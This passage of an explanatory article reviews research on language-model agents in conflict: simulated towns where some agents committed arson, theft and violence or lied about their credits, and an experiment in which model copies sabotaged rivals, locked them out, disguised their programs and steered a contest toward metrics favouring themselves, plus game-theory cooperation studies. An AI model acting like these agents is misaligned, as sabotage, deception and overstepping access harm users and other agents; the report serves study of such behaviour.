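| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0 | 0% | 10 |

The Gemini and Grok towns both averaged roughly 46 crimes per day while they lasted. The Gemini town's total was far higher because the Grok agents were all dead after about four days.

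The company says it ran each town several times and saw the same broad pattern, but it doesn't say how many times. These figures come from one representative run per town. The company also says the results are not causal claims about the models. The experiment can't show whether scarcity increased crime, because every agent in every town started with the same three credits. Testing that would require running towns on the same model with different numbers of starting credits.

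The kinds of crime suggest indirectly that a shortage of credits was not the main motive. According to Verdict, the Gemini agents committed 111 arsons and were involved in 507 physical conflicts. If both reports count crimes in the same way, that leaves only about 65 thefts. Theft is the only one of the three crimes that takes credits from somebody else, so it should have been much more common than physical conflict if the agents had mainly been after credits.

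The prompt gives agents a different reason to punch. Each agent has a need called Influence, which it can restore by writing good blogs, getting proposals accepted or asserting dominance physically, and punching is one of the prompt's examples. The next sentence includes a warning that physical violence is criminal. Hugging also restores Influence, so an agent doesn't need violence. All the towns used this prompt, so it can't explain why the Gemini agents punched so often and the Claude agents never did, but it may have increased violence among models that would break the rule.

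According to Akkil and colleagues, agents die only when their energy runs out or when the others vote to remove them, so a punch can't kill. Theft could contribute to a death by taking the credits a victim needs for energy. Fortune (2026) reported the Grok simulation's 183 crimes alongside its extinction within four days, but towns with more crime didn't consistently have more deaths. All ten agents survived in the town with the most crime, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed two crimes and died within a week because they didn't do what was necessary to stay alive.

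### The same models in mixed company

The mixed town had two agents running on Claude, two on GPT-5-mini, three on Grok and three on Gemini. The company's post reports 352 crimes there, but the paper's counts for individual agents add up to 237, and neither document explains the difference.

Two Gemini agents, Flora and Mira, committed 216 of those 237 crimes. The third, Anchor, committed three, even though its role description included instructions to create conflict and suggested physical confrontations as a way to do so. All three ran on the same model, so the choice of model alone doesn't determine how violent an agent becomes. The difference may have come from the agents' other instructions or from an early quarrel that they kept in memory.

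Crimes made up 0.4% of the Grok agents' actions in the mixed town, compared with 4.6% when they lived only with each other. Akkil and colleagues suggest that their more law-abiding neighbours restrained them. They may be right, but the comparison involves three agents in one run, and the variation among the Gemini agents shows how much three agents can differ by chance or role.

The change in the Claude agents was much smaller but attracted more attention. Emergence AI says they were peaceful among themselves but adopted intimidation and theft in the mixed town. In the paper's count, they committed three crimes in 8,168 actions, all by an agent whose role was to take risks that others avoid. This count excludes intimidation, so it may understate the coercion.

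Counting crimes also misses harm that agents do by talking. The researchers checked agents' statements against the town's records and found the most verified deception in the Claude town, where no agent had physically attacked another. In 18 cases, agents there asked others for a credit and claimed to have none left when they still had some to spend.

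## Are more capable language models more aggressive when their goals conflict?

More capable models aren't consistently more aggressive. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, gave copies of the same model conflicting tasks and the power to lock each other out. Copies of every model it tested attacked each other, but copies of the newest nearly always made peace in the end. Independent studies from 2026 mostly measured cooperation, which rose across one company's model generations and fell across another's.

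Earlier evidence doesn't show whether more capable language models are more aggressive when their goals conflict. The larger networks that fired more in Gathering had, unlike language models, learned that game from scratch, and the grid experiment's data gave little support to its claim that larger language models attack more.

### Three copies with incompatible tasks

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes the experiment, which the company based on behaviour it had seen in real use. In each episode, Anthropic gave three copies of a model four hours to rewrite the same program on a shared machine, and told each copy to use a different programming language. At first, no copy knew the others existed, and each had enough control over the machine to shut the others out. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model.

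With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began sabotaging their rivals' work while protecting their own, and the sabotage became more aggressive over time. They cut off each other's access, set up programs that repeatedly stopped rivals' work, and disguised their own programs as somebody else's.

Anthropic sorted the episodes by how they ended:

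- **Force:** one agent locked the others out.
- **Passivity:** all but one agent refused to continue.
- **Truce:** all three agreed on a way to end the conflict.
- **Not settled:** none of these happened.

With Mythos 5, 98% of 120 episodes ended in a truce, whereas most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. Chance can't plausibly explain so large a difference. Episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models mostly settled within two hours, while dozens with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 remained unsettled.

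Agents that reached a truce had usually worked out that their rivals were following conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. Many then left written apologies, removed their sabotage, explained the conflict and asked for a human to step in.

### Attacking, winning and making peace

A model's aggressiveness in this experiment could mean whether it attacks, how fast and effectively it attacks, or how its conflicts end. As models become more capable, one of these could change without the others changing.

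All the models attacked, so the experiment can't rank them by whether they attack. A milder conflict might reveal differences between them, for example one in which the agents knew about each other from the start.

Anthropic reports that agents running on the Mythos models often locked out their rivals before making peace. It concludes that more skilled models can take forceful action more quickly. But each agent fought copies of itself, so a more skilled attacker also faced a more skilled defender. Matching a Mythos agent against an Opus 4.6 agent would test more directly how well each can fight.

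Mythos 5 clearly did best on how conflicts ended, but in some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent won by force and later reversed this before the episode ended in a truce. For example, one agent might lock out two rivals after 20 minutes and restore their access an hour later, while in another episode three agents might keep undoing each other's work for four hours without locking anyone out. Judged by their endings, only the first episode would count as peaceful, even though it included a more effective attack.

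Anthropic concludes that skill in carrying out tasks and willingness to cooperate vary independently. Its evidence is the lockouts, which show that greater skill didn't keep agents from using force first. But the newest model made peace most often and the older ones least, so the endings alone suggest that the two traits are related. A handful of models from one company is also too small a sample to establish that they are unrelated.

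Willingness is hard to separate from skill here. Anthropic attributes the worst behaviour of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 to repeatedly failing to consider the other agents' goals, and an agent that can't work out why its rival is interfering has little basis for proposing a truce. Greater capability may therefore have made the Mythos agents better both at winning the fight and at seeing how to end it.

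A truce also left some users without what they had asked for. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents agreed to a contest between their versions of the program. They then competed over its rules, and the agent working in the Rust language looked for performance measures that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. The losing agents accepted the result and abandoned their own users' instructions.

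### What the experiment leaves open

The researchers created the conflict and gave the agents the access they needed to fight. The 98% figure therefore measures only how Mythos 5 agents behaved once they were in a conflict, not how often such conflicts occur in practice.

The agents could use force in every version of the experiment, so the results don't show how much of the harm depended on that ability. Without the power to lock each other out, they could still have overwritten each other's work, just as unarmed agents in the commons game still competed by eating faster. They might also have reached a truce sooner, because none could have hoped to win outright.

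The models differ in more than capability. De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) compare model generations in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* and warn that the generations also differ in training data, training from human feedback, size and safety tuning. Any of these differences could make a model more willing to call a truce. A cleaner test would vary how much reasoning a single model can do before it acts.

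The experiment also doesn't test the effect of scarcity. The agents were fighting for control of one system, which they couldn't divide the way two agents in Gathering can divide the apples. Giving each agent its own copy of the program would be the closest equivalent to a richer map, but it would remove the conflict. Researchers could try something in between, such as two copies for three agents.

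Another of Anthropic's tests did involve a limited resource: agents had to get jobs accepted by a system with finite capacity. When they had no other way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests. In one run they made 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs. Much like the unarmed agents in the commons game, they ruined the resource through overuse, without attacking each other. Anthropic reports no comparison between models for this test.

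Some newer models avoid conflict when they can work separately. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents build a computer game together over 12 hours. Agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 often made conflicting changes to the same files, then abandoned them. Those running Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview mostly kept to their own files, while those running Sonnet 5 shared files and still got most of their changes accepted. The agents with conflicting tasks had only one program to rewrite, so they couldn't work separately.

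### Cooperation rose at one company and fell at another

The broadest independent comparison comes from Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, who tested 25 models on 38 games. These are the cooperation rates of small models from successive generations:

| Company | Older | Middle | Newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o Mini, 50.3% | GPT-4.1 Mini, 38.5% | GPT-5 Mini, 6.3% |
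| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash, 8.3% | Gemini 2.5 Flash, 28.5% | Gemini 3 Flash, 56.8% |

If greater capability by itself made models less cooperative, the scores in both rows should fall as capability rises. Anthropic's four larger models in the study all scored between 69% and 71.5%. An index of competitiveness, based on games such as auctions, ranged only from 0.28 to 0.38 across all 25 models, so the models that cooperated least didn't compete much harder in those games.

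In the paper's own figures, defection rises from 49.7% with GPT-4o Mini to 93.7% with GPT-5 Mini, which is less than double. But the paper warns that an organisation making that switch would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The factor of 33 is the fall in cooperation between GPT-4o Mini and the even smaller GPT-5 Nano, which cooperated 1.5% of the time.

Comparisons between small and large models are less reliable because the two groups faced different opponents. The small models played each other as well as fixed strategies, while nine larger models played only fixed strategies. This could matter a lot for a model that reciprocates. Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 92.8% of the time after its opponent cooperated and 4.5% after its opponent defected. At those rates, it would cooperate about 75% of the time with an opponent that cooperated in 80% of rounds, but about 40% of the time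 with one that cooperated in 40%. Anthropic's small Haiku models cooperated 39 to 40% of the time, so their opponents might account for much of the gap between them and the larger Claude models.

Opus 4.6 had the highest cooperation rate of all 25 models, but it was among the worst at ending the conflict over the shared program. Sonnet 4.6 shows a similar contrast. It cooperated at about the same rate, and its agents committed no crimes in the simulated town where they lived only with each other. A high cooperation rate in simple games evidently doesn't guarantee restraint when an agent believes someone is sabotaging its work.

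Retaliation may explain part of this contrast. Both models answered nearly every defection in kind. Retaliating protects a player from exploitation in a game with clear moves. In Anthropic's experiment, however, agents mistook the side effects of a rival's task for deliberate obstruction. A model that reliably retaliates could turn such an accident into a long fight. Telling the agents at the start why their rivals were interfering would test this explanation.

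### Newer models depend more on the situation

An average cooperation rate can also hide differences in how a model treats different partners. De Melo and colleagues had models play 20 rounds of the Prisoner's Dilemma against scripted partners. Half of the partners were generous, and the other half used an extortion strategy, exploiting the model but cooperating just often enough to keep it cooperating. Claude's average cooperation rate hardly changed, from 56.8% for Claude 3.5 to 56.7% for Claude 4.6, while GPT's rose from 42.9% for GPT-4o to 54.4% for GPT-5.2.

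A model that treated its partners as they treated it would also average around 50% cooperation in this design. The three newer models cooperated 91.2% of the time with generous partners and 17.7% with extortionate ones. They differed from each other in the last round, when a partner can no longer retaliate. With generous partners, Claude 4.6 always cooperated, GPT-5.2 always defected, and Gemini 3's choice depended on the partner's reputation and facial expression.

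Some of the older models' defection probably came from misunderstanding the game. In a control game where cooperating always earned a player more, whatever its partner did, the older models cooperated only about 60% of the time, while the newer ones always cooperated. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the newer models had to explain every decision. The researchers asked the older models for explanations only in runs separate from the main ones, because asking can change behaviour.

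When a game is played only once, newer models can look much less cooperative. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on four social dilemmas and told each to maximise its own points. The newer models, including small ones and ones that didn't reason before answering, defected nearly every time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time, except in a public goods game, where it contributed only about a fifth of the time.

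The researchers then added rules that can make cooperation worthwhile for a selfish player. Players could repeat the game, hand their decision to a mediator whose plan everyone knew, or agree on payments that depended on what each player did. The table gives average earnings on a scale where 0 is what players get if all defect and 1 is what they get if all cooperate:

| Rules | All six models | GPT-4o |
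|---|---|---|
| One round, nothing added | 0.07 | −0.13 |
| Repeated game | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| Mediator | 0.70 | 0.24 |
| Contract with payments | 0.80 | 0.45 |

GPT-4o earned the least under all four sets of rules, so the models that had defected in the single round could cooperate profitably once the rules rewarded it. Most of the reasons these models wrote referred to their own earnings. The results fit the view that newer models respond more strongly to incentives. They are not evidence that newer models are hostile, and none of the games included an attack.

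### Failing to help and following selfish instructions

Self-interest can't explain every failure to cooperate. In *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* by Yadav, Black and Sourbut (2026), ten copies of a model exchanged information they needed for their tasks. Senders lost nothing by sharing, and the researchers told all the agents to maximise the group's revenue. OpenAI's o3 completed 17% of the tasks that perfect cooperation would have allowed, while the weaker o3-mini completed 50%.

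Across eight models, the correlation between general capability and performance was 0.16. With so few models, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8, so a strong relationship in either direction is still possible.

Yadav and colleagues then tested willingness and competence separately. When software requested everything the agents needed and they only had to share it, o3 reached 15% of the maximum and o3-mini 17%. When software did the sharing instead, both exceeded 90%. So both models could do the tasks but often failed to share, and o3's lower score in the original test doesn't show that it was less willing than o3-mini. Not all capable models failed to share, since Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99% and Claude Sonnet 4 reached 91% when they only had to share.

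Newer models may also do more harm because they follow selfish instructions more faithfully. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (February 2026), Willis, Zhao and colleagues had models write strategies for social dilemmas, with instructions either to serve the group or to exploit it. They report that when agents put individual gain first, recent models tended to produce worse outcomes for the group than older ones.

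The clearest example was a game in which players shared a resource they could exhaust. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5 Mini came close to the worst possible result unless most agents were instructed to serve the group. The older Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B did better, but their exploitative strategies differed little from their cooperative ones. The gap between the two sets of strategies, relative to the variation within each set, was 0.2 for Llama and 0.1 for Mistral, compared with 0.4 to 0.6 for the three newer models. The older models also often failed to turn their ideas into working programs, which probably left them with simpler strategies. Their groups may have kept more of the resource partly because the models were worse at following instructions to be selfish.
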